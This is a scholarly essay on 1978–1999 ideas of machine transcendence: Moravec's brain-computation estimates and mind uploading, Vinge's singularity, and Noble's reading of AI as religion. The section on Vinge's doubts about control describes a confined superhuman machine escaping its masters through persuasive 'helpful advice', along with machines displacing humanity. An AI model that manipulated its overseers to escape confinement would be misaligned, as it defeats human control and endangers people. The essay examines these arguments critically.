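# Machine Transcendence as Ideology: How Technology Studies Read Mind Children, Uploading and the Singularity

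## Machine successors, uploading and the scholars who wrote about them

Machine transcendence is the hope or forecast that intelligent machines will carry mind beyond the limits of human bodies, biology and death. It took its modern form between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, mostly in North America. A few researchers forecast that machines would think better than people and then displace them as the leading form of intelligence. Some added that people might survive this change by copying their minds into computers. In the 1990s historians and cultural theorists responded. They mostly asked what such forecasts expressed rather than assessing the engineering, and their answers included a Christian hope of salvation, contempt for the body and the interests of a privileged few.

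### Forecasters and scholars

Hans Moravec, an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist, is the central figure among the forecasters. *Hans P. Moravec*, the biography on his web page, says he earned a Stanford doctorate in 1980 for a robot with a television camera that crossed cluttered obstacle courses in about five hours. He then directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University for twenty-five years, with money from the US Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Vernor Vinge, the other main forecaster, worked in the department of mathematical sciences at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction.

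Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took the word "singularity" from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, and the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence from I. J. Good, who had published it in 1965. Vinge also thought that science-fiction writers had perhaps felt the force of the idea first, because their trade obliged them to write specific stories about what technology might do. Moravec's laboratory work had close ties to fiction too. He told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that he got A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A* through a book-club offer when he was about ten, and that he identified with the giant thinking computer in it.

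The scholars on the other side worked in technology studies, the historical, sociological and cultural study of how people make technologies and what they mean. The label is loose, since it has to cover both a historian and a literary theorist. John McCarthy, a wary outsider who founded Stanford's AI laboratory and supervised Moravec's thesis, gave an early description of such work when he reviewed a collection of essays. In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) placed the collection in a genre that approaches a scientific field through the social sciences and humanities.

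The historian David Noble made his name with two Marxist studies of American industry. In the second, *Forces of Production* (1984), he argued that military funding and preferences had determined which kind of automated machine tool American factories got, even though it had no clear economic advantage. The obituary *David F. Noble* (2011), from the journal *Technology and Culture*, traces his path from these studies to a long critique of the Western belief in progress. N. Katherine Hayles was a literary theorist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Both had studied chemistry. Noble had majored in it along with history, and Hayles held an advanced degree in it.

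### Five works, 1978 to 1999

The sequence begins with *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), which describes both a future in which machines outcompete humans and a procedure for moving a living mind into a computer. The typescript is dated 1978, the year scholars usually cite, but Moravec's own publication list shows that the science-fiction magazine *Analog* printed the article in February 1979.

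Harvard University Press published the book-length version, Moravec's *Mind Children*, in October 1988. The title is his name for intelligent machines, which he saw as humanity's descendants and heirs. According to Blair's summary, Moravec now expected machines to equal human intellect by 2040; in 1978 he had thought ten years might be enough.

Vinge gave his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He had first raised the subject in print ten years earlier, in an opinion column for *Omni* magazine, as he notes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In 1993 he predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, relying on the trend in computer hardware that Moravec had charted in *Mind Children*. Moravec had a paper in the same NASA volume as Vinge's essay.

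In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the first of the two scholarly books, Noble argues that Western technology has been a religious undertaking for a thousand years. One of its eleven chapters, "The Immortal Mind", covers artificial intelligence, and others cover atomic weapons, space exploration and genetic engineering. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), Hayles argues that uploading rests on the mistaken idea that information can move from one material body to another without losing anything. Her larger subject is the history of that idea since the 1940s. Neither book is mainly about AI forecasts. Noble and Hayles discuss Moravec as part of a much longer history, which helps to explain why they often quote him but seldom check his arithmetic.

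Artificial intelligence was in a slump when most of these works appeared. Expert systems, which apply rules gathered from human specialists, drew heavy investment in the 1980s but then disappointed many buyers, who found them too narrow and too easily outdated. At the end of 1987, DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle and shifted its computing research to other areas. This began what *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes as a two-decade winter. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), no system of the 1990s showed general human intelligence, though many did useful commercial and military work inside larger software.

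Moravec did not dispute any of this. His 1993 NASA paper, *The Universal Robot*, compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates. In his 1994 review of *The Brain Makers*, he blamed the commercial bust on companies that had rushed half-developed techniques to market. He expected machine intelligence to spread anyway as computers grew more powerful.

### What the main terms mean

**Uploading** means copying the information in a brain into a computer so that, according to its advocates, the person goes on living there. Moravec wrote in 1978 of transferring a mind, and Hayles wrote of downloading consciousness, but they meant the same operation. Even if a program behaved exactly as a particular woman did, people could still disagree about whether she had survived. Moravec believed that she would have, because he took a person to be the pattern and process in a body rather than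 the matter that carries them. This view is called pattern identity.

The **successor picture** is the view that AI will consist of agents with goals of their own that surpass humans and take their place. In Moravec's words, "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe." An expert system, by contrast, is a tool, and someone who expects AI to consist of ever better tools has no successor to worry about or welcome. The successor picture does not depend on uploading. Moravec's 1978 article first described how machines would leave humanity behind, and only then introduced copying minds, as an extra for "the egomaniacs among us" who wanted to keep up.

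**Singularity** is Vinge's term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Von Neumann had used the word for the effect of accelerating progress in general, but Vinge thought that progress without superhuman intelligence would produce only a glut of technology. He listed four ways a singularity could happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent on their own, computer networks could do so together with their users, people and computers could become very closely linked, or the human brain could be improved biologically. Only the first involves machines alone, so a singularity could come about with humans, much altered, still at the centre of it.

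**Embodiment** is the dependence of thought and selfhood on a particular living body in a particular setting. Moravec agreed with Hayles that a mind must run on something, but she held that the character of thinking comes from the bodily form that does it, so a change of body would change the thought.

"Posthuman" is more confusing because both camps used it. Vinge's post-human era is a future period in which humans are no longer the most intelligent beings. Hayles used the word for a view that already existed when she wrote, in which the human is an information pattern that can join seamlessly with intelligent machines.

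The term **millenarianism**, from the study of movements and beliefs, means belief in an approaching total transformation of the world that will bring salvation, at least for some. *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, Scialabba's review of Noble's book, gives the Christian background. The first disciples expected Jesus to return immediately and establish the kingdom of God on earth, and Christians also came to expect that his return would restore the perfection Adam had lost. Scholars also apply such language to people who believe in no god. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) grouped Moravec with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others under the name "Apocalyptic AI", while noting that nearly all of them reject the God of Judaism and Christianity.

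**Transhumanism** is the movement that favours using technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. Moravec had ties to it, and in 1994 he contributed a paper to the first conference of the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist organisation. But a transhumanist may want only a drug that adds forty healthy years, and need not expect machines to replace people.

### Two senses of "ideology"

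Critics who call machine transcendence an ideology can mean simply that it is a set of beliefs that scholars explain by the culture or the interests it serves. They can also make the stronger claim that the beliefs hide those interests, often from the believers themselves.

The belief in progress shows the difference. Noble's last book, *Beyond the Promised Land* (2005), dealt with ideologies of progress that, according to the obituary, encourage people to accept present hardship because a glorious future will make up for it. A historian who uses "ideology" in the weaker sense would ask where that belief came from and who found it appealing. One who uses it in the stronger sense would add that somebody benefits from the hardship now, and that the promise of a glorious future keeps the sufferers from noticing. Noble sympathized with the second approach. In *Digital Diploma Mills* (2001) he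 quoted the French philosopher Michel Foucault on the need to unmask institutions that look neutral but in fact keep one social class in power.

The weaker charge needs only a documented link between a belief and its surroundings, but the stronger one requires a beneficiary and some concealment. The forecasters did not obviously conceal their motives. Kurzweil called his work a spiritual quest, and Geraci credits him and his fellow authors with intellectual honesty about it. Moravec told Blair that as a child he had been disappointed to find he was not a robot. He also said openly that automation would "retire the entire human race", and proposed taxes on robot-run industry to support everyone. A critic who wants to make the stronger charge has to look beyond the forecasters' stated hopes and examine who paid for the research and who stood to gain.

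### One sentence, three questions

People can ask whether minds will be copied into machines by 2050, whether that would be good, and why anyone believes it will happen. Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from answering one of these questions as if it were another.

Engineers respond to a prediction of uploading by asking how finely someone would have to scan a brain, how much computing the copy would need, and when that much computing will be affordable. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's processing power and memory, extended past trends, and concluded that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. Other engineers could dispute the inputs. Vinge reports that at an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware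 was ten to forty years from parity with the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the machines of 1992 might have been short by a factor of ten billion. Because the disagreement was about neurons, better measurements of them would bear on it in a way that facts about anyone's religious upbringing would not.

A moral philosopher can accept the forecast date and still ask whether the change would be welcome. An uploaded copy may be the same person, or the procedure may kill her and leave a very good likeness. Someone also has to decide who gets uploaded and what happens to those who decline. The forecasters raised such concerns themselves. Vinge passed on a warning from a reader of his draft that raising the intelligence of individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite". He also doubted that an immortal mind,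 which would have to keep growing, could feel much kinship with the person it had once been.

A historian can ask why educated people in the late twentieth century found it credible that minds would be copied, and why claims about computing power so often came with a promise of immortality, without deciding whether minds will be copied. Geraci compares the Western visions with those in Japan, where people also build robots with enthusiasm but Buddhist and Shinto ideas have encouraged the hope that robots will be partners in this world. The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that engineering alone does not produce the wish to leave the body. Geraci also insists that the Western visions matter for public debate "whether or not they are plausible".

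The three inquiries overlap. To say that a mind can be copied is to make a philosophical claim, and if Hayles is right about embodiment, no scanner will be precise enough to make it true. Her argument therefore bears on whether uploading can happen, although she made it as a literary theorist in a work of cultural history. Reviewing the book for the *Chicago Tribune*, Susan Duhig wrote that it examines how people came to ask whether a mind could be downloaded into a computer, and argues that this is the wrong question.

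## What Moravec and Vinge argued

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec began by asking how much computing a machine would need to do what a brain does. In the 1980s nobody understood most of the brain well enough to say. The best exception was the retina, a sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, half a millimetre thick and less than a square centimetre in area. Computer vision researchers had spent twenty years writing programs that pick out the same features of an image as the retina does. Moravec could count the instructions those programs used and scale the count up to the whole brain.

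Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, described the retina as a series of stages. About 100 million photocells receive the light. Layers of other cells average and compare the signals, and the results leave the eye along a million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image about ten times a second, signalling an edge or a movement there, for instance. A vision program needs at least 100 instructions to compute one such report from a television picture. Hence:

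1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports per second × 100 instructions per report = 1 billion instructions per second

The Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time, had about that much power.

The next step, from the retina to the whole brain, is much rougher. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. Moravec chose 10,000, which he called a compromise, and got 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain. In 1998 he kept the retina figure but scaled by volume alone, which raised the total to 100 trillion. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that he had originally scaled by the number of neurons. He seems to have misremembered, since that method would have given only 1 trillion. The two obvious ways of scaling therefore differ by a factor of a hundred, and nothing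 about the retina shows which is right.

In 1998 Moravec offered two checks on the higher figure. One used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov the year before. A general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 trillion instructions per second to play chess as Deep Blue did, roughly a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two players evenly matched, as the results suggested. But he had no separate measurement of how much of his brain Kasparov used for chess, and one thirtieth is just the value that makes the numbers agree.

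His other check, on memory, is a little better because it starts from the number of synapses (the junctions between neurons), which has nothing to do with the retina. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, which is a guess, the brain holds 100 trillion bytes. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could carry out in a second, so a brain with that much memory ought to run at about 100 trillion instructions per second.

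Moravec conceded that even the higher figure was probably too low to simulate every neuron. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows each one 1,000 instructions per second, and a neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time. This is sensible for a new machine mind, since its builders can use any method that works, but an uploaded mind has to reproduce a particular person and may need far more computing power.

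### From computing power to dates

To estimate when computers would match the brain, Moravec plotted how much computing power a dollar had bought since the beginning of the twentieth century, when the machines were mechanical and needed a human operator. The cost of a given amount of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. A typical desktop computer fell short of the brain by a factor of about a million (1,000 × 1,000), so personal computers would catch up in forty years. A supercomputer fell short by a factor of only 10,000. Moravec expected it to catch up in "a little over twenty years", although his own trend gives nearly twenty-seven.

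By 1998 Moravec thought computer power was growing faster than before. It had doubled every two years after the Second World War and every eighteen months in the 1980s, and now seemed to be doubling every year.

| | 1989 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the retina | 1 billion instructions per second | 1 billion |
| Brain relative to retina | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| Matching the brain | 10 trillion instructions per second | 100 trillion |
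| Thousandfold fall in the cost of computing | every 20 years | every 10 years |
| That power in a personal computer | in about 40 years | before 2030 |

Moravec raised the target tenfold and kept roughly the same date. At the older rate of improvement, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by less than seven years, and at the faster rate by only a little over three. A break in the price trend would have upset the forecast much more, and Moravec knew that engineers regularly predicted one. He recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced people had written many articles warning that chips with details 3 micrometres wide were close to the limit. By 1996, similar warnings concerned details of 0.1 micrometres.

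His early forecasts had failed for a different reason. In the 1970s he had estimated that the brain performed about a trillion operations per second and that a million linked microprocessors could match it. His ten-year forecast assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, which nobody paid for. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, called that proposal implausible. His later forecasts require no special effort, because ordinary customers keep the price falling by buying ordinary computers. These claims about price are the most easily measured part of his case, and Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate".

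Moravec thought that the AI software of the 1980s had no real knowledge of its subjects. For example, a medical program given the symptoms of a faulty car would probably prescribe an antibiotic. He expected faster progress from robots that had to see and move, and wanted their builders to roughly follow the course of animal evolution. He predicted that general-purpose robots would appear around 2000. Later ones would learn from signals of success and trouble, and by about 2020 they might have an internal simulator for rehearsing actions before trying them. By about 2030, their makers could add reasoning programs bought from the conventional AI industry. He did not support these dates with a calculation comparable to the one he gave for hardware.

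Moravec attributed AI's disappointing progress to a lack of computing power. He argued that the computers available to individual AI programs had stayed at about 1 million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because the field kept moving to cheaper machines as prices fell. By 1998 they had reached 500 million, and programs were reading text, recognising speech and steering vehicles across country. Chess was the exception, progressing steadily throughout, and computer companies had always lent their best machines for it.

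Moravec recalled that McCarthy had believed the opposite, that existing computers were fast enough and the field was short of ideas, enough to require "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), McCarthy still advised Harvard University Press to publish the book, and predicted that most readers would find some of its ideas convincing and others not.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the mechanism in a published exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998). He asked whether, if the speed of the typical researcher's computer sets the pace of AI, it would help to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire everyone else. A chart of computer prices does not show whether faster hardware brings intelligence with it, though that is still a factual question.

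### Why the machines would be successors

A machine as capable as a person could remain a tool. Moravec expected it to become a successor because of how he understood evolution.

In Moravec's account, human DNA contains about a billion bits of information, which natural selection accumulated by trial and error over at least three billion years. Learning is faster because an animal that learns does not need a new body for each experiment. Once animals could pass on what they had learned, and especially once humans had language, knowledge began to evolve outside the genes. Printing and then computers sped this up further, until industrial societies were making discoveries in years that had taken biological evolution millions of years.

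Culture still needed people to store much of it and to build everything, but Moravec thought this dependence was temporary. In the passages from *Mind Children* collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he predicts that machines will sooner or later know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture could then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would "find itself out of a job", a change he called a genetic takeover.

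The argument so far shows only that machines could do without people. A machine culture that no longer needed its human founders might still keep them in comfort, as Moravec hoped it would. His argument that humans would also lose their place as the leading minds depends on competition.

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, imagined a distant future in which intelligent programs have turned most of the inhabited universe into a computer network. They live in something like a free market, where they sell their work for memory and computing time, and those that cannot earn enough shrink and disappear. Uploaded humans live there too, but at a severe disadvantage, which Moravec compared to plodding in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. He thought that a human mind deprived of all sensation would break down, so an upload, unlike an artificial mind, would need a simulated body and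 surroundings. He supposed that these might take a thousand times as much storage as the mind itself.

An upload could remedy this by economising. It could first give up most of its simulated body, keeping only the details it noticed, and then replace its slower mental processes with programs bought from the machines. Each purchase would make sense, but the result would be a mind of great clarity that, Moravec wrote, could "in no sense be considered any longer human". He had reached a similar conclusion in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986), where he argued that because long-run survival requires "change in directions not of your own choosing", it ultimately makes no difference whether machines carry on alone or together with copies of people.

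Some of this can be studied empirically. Economists could examine, for example, whether competition among minds that can rewrite themselves would strip away everything that does not help them compete, and whether owners or governments could prevent it. But no evidence about evolution could show that people ought to welcome the result. Moravec plainly welcomed it. In the closing pages of *Mind Children* he said he had argued for the goal of using our limited foresight to help evolution see further. The journalist Platt, in *Superhumanism*, summed up Moravec's attitude by asking whether anyone really wants more millennia of "the same old human soap opera".

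### The operation

Moravec turned to uploading, which would take the mind out of the brain, after he found other ways of keeping up with the machines inadequate. Genetic engineers might design better humans, but these would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures, and would think with neurons that switch fewer than a thousand times a second. Moravec called such a superhuman "a second-rate kind of robot". A surgeon might instead transplant a living brain into a robot body, but the brain would remain as limited as before.

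In the version Moravec adapted from *Mind Children*, the patient lies in an operating room, fully conscious, with only her skull anaesthetised. Beside her is a computer as powerful as a human brain but with no program to run. A robot surgeon opens her skull and rests its hand on the surface of the brain. Instruments in the hand scan the first few millimetres, mapping the chemistry in three dimensions and recording the pulses that pass among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how brains are built to write a program that models this layer, then starts it on the computer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until the two sets of outputs match almost perfectly.

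The patient then gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand replace the top layer's signals to the rest of her brain with the program's output. She presses it, lets go and presses again, and should notice no difference. When she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The layer still receives signals but no longer affects anything, so the surgeon cuts it out and sucks it away. Then the hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and begins on the next layer.

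By the time the skull is empty, the patient's mind is running on the computer. According to Moravec, she has not lost consciousness or even her train of thought. The surgeon lifts out its hand, and her abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, she opens her eyes in a new body, in the style, colour and material of her choice.

The surgery is slow so that it is hard to name a moment at which the patient might have died. At each stage she loses no more than a thin layer, and she has already tried out its replacement. In the 1986 version the steps are even smaller, with the surgeon replacing clumps of about 100 neurons.

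Moravec thought a person could survive a quick transfer too. "For the squeamish", he suggested a single scan of the whole brain without surgery, from which a new person could be made while the customer waited. He also proposed a portable computer worn for most of a person's life. It would learn to anticipate everything she said and did, until it could fool her friends on the telephone, and when she died it would move into a mechanical body and take over her affairs. Because this device might never scan her brain in detail, it would copy her behavior but only infer how she produced it. Someone who accepts the surgery as survival could reasonably reject the mimic for that reason.

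### The argument for pattern identity

If a single scan can produce a second person while the first is still sitting in the chair, the gradual story is no help, and Moravec needed an argument about what a person is. He gave it in 1986. He called the view he opposed body identity: a person is the stuff of her body, and she survives only as long as that stuff continues. His own view was pattern identity. Set out as premises and a conclusion, his argument runs as follows:

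1. A person is the pattern and the process going on in her head and body, not the machinery that supports them.
2. The same pattern and process can continue in different machinery.
3. A sufficiently faithful upload preserves the person's pattern and process.
4. Therefore the person survives the upload, even if her original body dies.

The first premise is philosophical, and the argument depends mostly on it. No measurement of an upload could settle it. The second is familiar from everyday cases, such as copying a text from paper to a computer. Engineers and neuroscientists could investigate the third, provided someone first specified how faithful an upload must be.

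Moravec defended his view of personal identity with a thought experiment about a matter transmitter, familiar from science fiction. The transmitter scans a traveller atom by atom and takes her apart as it goes, while a receiver elsewhere builds a duplicate from local atoms. On the body-identity view, the machine kills the traveller and an impostor arrives. Moravec argued instead that her pattern moves continuously from one lump of "jelly" through the beam into another and is never destroyed.

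Moravec argued that if two receivers picked up the same signal, both of the people who stepped out would be the traveller, even though it seems that at most one of them could be. He compared a person to the message "I am not jelly", which remained one message however many copies of his book the publisher printed, and which would be lost only when the last copy and the last memory of it were gone.

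Moravec saw that people, unlike messages, go on changing, which complicated the comparison. The two travellers begin to have different experiences and gradually become two people. He argued that killing one of them at the moment of arrival would mean losing nobody, because the other could still do everything she might have done, but that killing one after a year would be the murder of a unique human being. Between those points the loss grows gradually, and he thought it as hard to say when the second person begins as to say when a fetus becomes a person.

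Moravec's wording is more cautious than his conclusion. He said it was "most useful" to count one message rather than many, but a useful way of counting messages may not settle whether anyone should be calm about dying. He thought the fear of dying would persist even in someone who accepted the argument, and dismissed it as a leftover from our "one-copy past". His first premise locates the person in the head and body, but the surgeon copies only the brain and lets the body die.

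### Backups, mergers and the dead

Moravec drew a series of increasingly strange consequences from pattern identity. The simplest was that an uploaded person could store a backup copy of her mind on some future equivalent of magnetic tape. If an accident destroyed the machine running her mind, someone could load the copy into another machine, and she would lose only what had happened to her since the recording. Moravec wrote that permanent death would be highly unlikely with enough copies in enough places.

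A mind in this form could also run a thousand times faster than before, travel between planets as a laser signal and combine its memories with those of other minds. Moravec thought that people would find it hard to resist combining memories, because somebody else would always have better skills to offer. In time a person would mostly remember things that had happened to others, while her own memories spread among strangers. Moravec offered individuals a way to avoid death, but in the world he described, "individual" and "death" had lost their present meaning. He did not regard this as a defect, because he thought that everyone who lives long enough turns into someone else anyway.

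He also hoped to recover people who had died without leaving a tape. In a passage from *Mind Children* quoted in The New Atlantis, he noted that archaeologists already draw conclusions about historical figures from old documents and X-rays of mummies. He supposed that superintelligent archaeologists with far better instruments could reconstruct the long dead "in near-perfect detail". They might use a person's genetic code, handwriting, medical records and the memories of associates. The New Atlantis objects that almost all of this evidence is external. An email, for example, records what someone wanted others to read, which may not be what she thought. The objection is strong on Moravec's own terms, because if a person is a pattern, many slightly different patterns would have left the same letters and bones, and the archaeologists could not tell which of them had been Isaac Newton.

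In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec went far beyond the instruction counts with which he began. He argued that future minds would be so powerful that, even if they spent only a tiny fraction of their effort on the human past, they would replay all of it many times, in many variations. He concluded that the present moment is "almost certainly" one of these replays, though he admitted that no one can check this from the inside.

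### Minsky's version

Like Moravec, Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected people to replace their brains. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an article for *Scientific American*, Minsky (1994) argued that medicine would never defeat ageing altogether, because cells make random mistakes in too many ways for the body to correct them all. He looked instead to nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom, to supply replacement parts for the whole body and eventually for the brain.

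Minsky also argued that an engineer copying a brain would need to copy only enough of each part to produce its important effects on the others. He reasoned that living systems generally evolve so that each part is insensitive to most of what happens inside the smaller parts it depends on, because otherwise brains would not work at all. He also used work by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who had reviewed experiments on memory and found that people retain no more than about 2 bits per second for any extended period. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to about 3 billion bits, less than the capacity of a compact disc.

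He borrowed Moravec's term "mind-children" and saw no point in dividing the future into "us" and "them". His answer to the question in his title was yes, "but they will be our children". He also asked several audiences about living much longer, and was amazed that at least three quarters of them seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. His scientist friends mostly disagreed, saying that they had enough unsolved problems to fill centuries. The polls were informal, but they show that the appeal of a very long life varied with the audience, regardless of what people thought of the engineering.

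### Vinge's runaway

Vinge took the hardware trend from Moravec. His own argument is about what happens once a mind surpasses ordinary human intelligence by any of the four routes he describes.

Good had supplied the central step in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added an argument about speed. Natural selection works by trial in the world, one generation at a time, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations much faster still would outpace humans as humans had outpaced natural selection, and changes that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might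 arrive within a century.

The weak point is the assumption that each improvement makes the next one quicker. If the problems get harder faster than the designers get cleverer, progress slows down. Vinge wrote only that there "seems no reason" why progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent beings, on a still shorter time scale. He did describe how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons were as powerful as the minority at the 1992 workshop suspected, or if philosophers such as John Searle were right that no program could have a mind, computing power might level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. There would be some very powerful hardware, but it would never "wake up".

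Vinge argued that prediction fails because minds that humans cannot model would make the important decisions. He distinguished "weakly" superhuman intelligence, which is a human mind running faster, from "strongly" superhuman intelligence, which differs in kind. A thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would probably not add up to a single human insight. Blair quotes another of his comparisons, in which Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could. Both examples concern intelligence rather than the amount of change, since a historian from 1800 would find the present surprising but somebody could explain it to her.

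Even so, Vinge said a good deal about the period after the singularity. He expected, for instance, minds that could be copied and merged and that would communicate far faster than people can speak. His claim is best read as one about detail and motives. People can guess at some of the abilities such minds would have, but not at what they would want to do with them.

Vinge's dates were unusually definite. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising such things within thirty years. Vinge did not want a date that could keep being postponed, so he committed himself to 2005 to 2030, which is the easiest of his claims to test.

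### Vinge's doubts about control

Good forecast that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge considered three ways of preventing trouble and had little faith in any of them. The first was to ban the research. He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

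The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed confining a superhuman machine and examining its answers safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner. In that time, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free. The escape requires only the weak kind of superhuman mind, but it also requires the masters to act on the advice, and Vinge did not consider the possibility that they would be patient enough to ignore it.

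The remaining possibility was to build rules into the machine, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous models. He did not estimate how much the rules would reduce a machine's ability. Engineers can measure this in particular systems, and the argument becomes weaker if the loss is small.

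Vinge and Moravec both reasoned from competition. Moravec expected it to wear away the human features of uploaded minds, and Vinge expected it to defeat bans and safeguards. But Moravec could call humanity's replacement the success of its children, while Vinge listed "the physical extinction of the human race" as a possibility and suggested it might not be the most frightening one. He thought human-like minds might survive as components, confined to some narrow task and so devoted to it that a person of his own day who behaved the same way would be put in a mental hospital.

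Vinge had hoped that enhancing human beings, through better networks and closer links between people and computers, would be a clearly safer course. If humans became their own successors, he thought, they might at least remember where they came from. By the end of the essay he was less sure, because humans had evolved to see competition as deadly. A creature built from nothing might turn out more benign than one whose core was "based on fang and talon".

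## Noble and the reading of artificial intelligence as religion

Moravec and Vinge based their arguments on the price of computing and on competition. David Noble asked why engineers had wanted thinking machines, and in *The Religion of Technology* he traced that desire to Christianity.

In his introduction, Noble said he meant his title "literally and historically." He argued that technology and Christian belief had grown up together in the West, and that religious belief still filled the work of technologists. He was not speaking metaphorically, as people do when they say that we worship our gadgets or that engineers form a priesthood. He thought the connection was most obvious in the United States, where enthusiasm for technology and expectation of Christ's return were both unusually strong, often in the same people.

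The historical part of Noble's thesis is that Christians promoted the useful arts because they hoped for salvation. The modern part is that the same hope drives people who build rockets and computers, including many who would deny it. In a passage quoted in *Revisiting “The Religion of Technology”*, a post on the technology and society blog The Frailest Thing, he described their religious compulsion as "largely unconscious" and hidden behind a secular vocabulary. The modern part is much harder to establish, and his chapter on AI depends on it.

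### From Erigena to the space programme

Noble's story begins in the ninth century at the court of Charles the Bald, Charlemagne's grandson. According to Felix Stalder's review of Noble in the *Canadian Journal of Communication*, the philosopher John Scotus Erigena taught there that God had given Adam the knowledge behind the mechanical arts, and that the Fall had obscured it. He held that people could recover part of humanity's original likeness to God by practising these arts. Christians who sought salvation had usually withdrawn from the world, but this teaching gave them a reason to work on it.

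In the twelfth century Joachim of Fiore, an abbot in southern Italy, added urgency by teaching that history was nearing its end and that knowledge would increase as it did. Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century Franciscan friar, combined the two ideas. He thought the useful arts would restore humanity's likeness to God and help Christians withstand the Antichrist, and he took progress in these arts as a sign that the promised kingdom was close.

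More than three centuries later, the English statesman Francis Bacon gave science the task of relieving human hardship and regaining the command over nature that Adam had lost. Noble traces this idea from Bacon's Puritan admirers to the Freemasons, whom he credits with a large part in creating the engineering profession, and then to the inventors and utopian writers of nineteenth-century America. The atomic bomb made the end of the world seem possible again, and Noble finds the old expectations in the work on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering that followed.

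Noble took much of the medieval part of his account from other scholars, who do not all agree. The historian Lynn White had argued in the 1960s that Christianity gave Europe its distinctive attitude to technology. According to *Christianity and the History of Technology* (2012), on the blog The Frailest Thing, George Ovitt's study of the question is still the most thorough, and Ovitt found good reason to qualify White's claims significantly. The blog is similarly cautious about Noble's account of Benedictine monks as treating work and tools as a means of grace.

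A review in The New York Review of Books (December 1998) also criticizes Noble's account of the seventeenth century. Many Christians then expected the Last Judgment soon, but relatively few expected the saints to rule on earth for a thousand years first. Only the second group had a religious reason to improve the world in preparation, since improvements would be pointless if the world were about to end. Noble treats the two groups as one, which makes the religious demand for technology look more widespread than it was.

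### "The Immortal Mind"

Noble begins his chapter on AI with Descartes. According to Alex Trotter, who summarised the chapter in a review for an anarchist magazine, Descartes regarded the mind as a gift from heaven and the body as "always a hindrance to the mind in its thinking". He believed that thinking without the body was possible and desirable. His successors in mathematics tried to state the rules of thought so exactly that a mechanism could follow them. Noble presents their work as the start of an effort to free the mind from the body.

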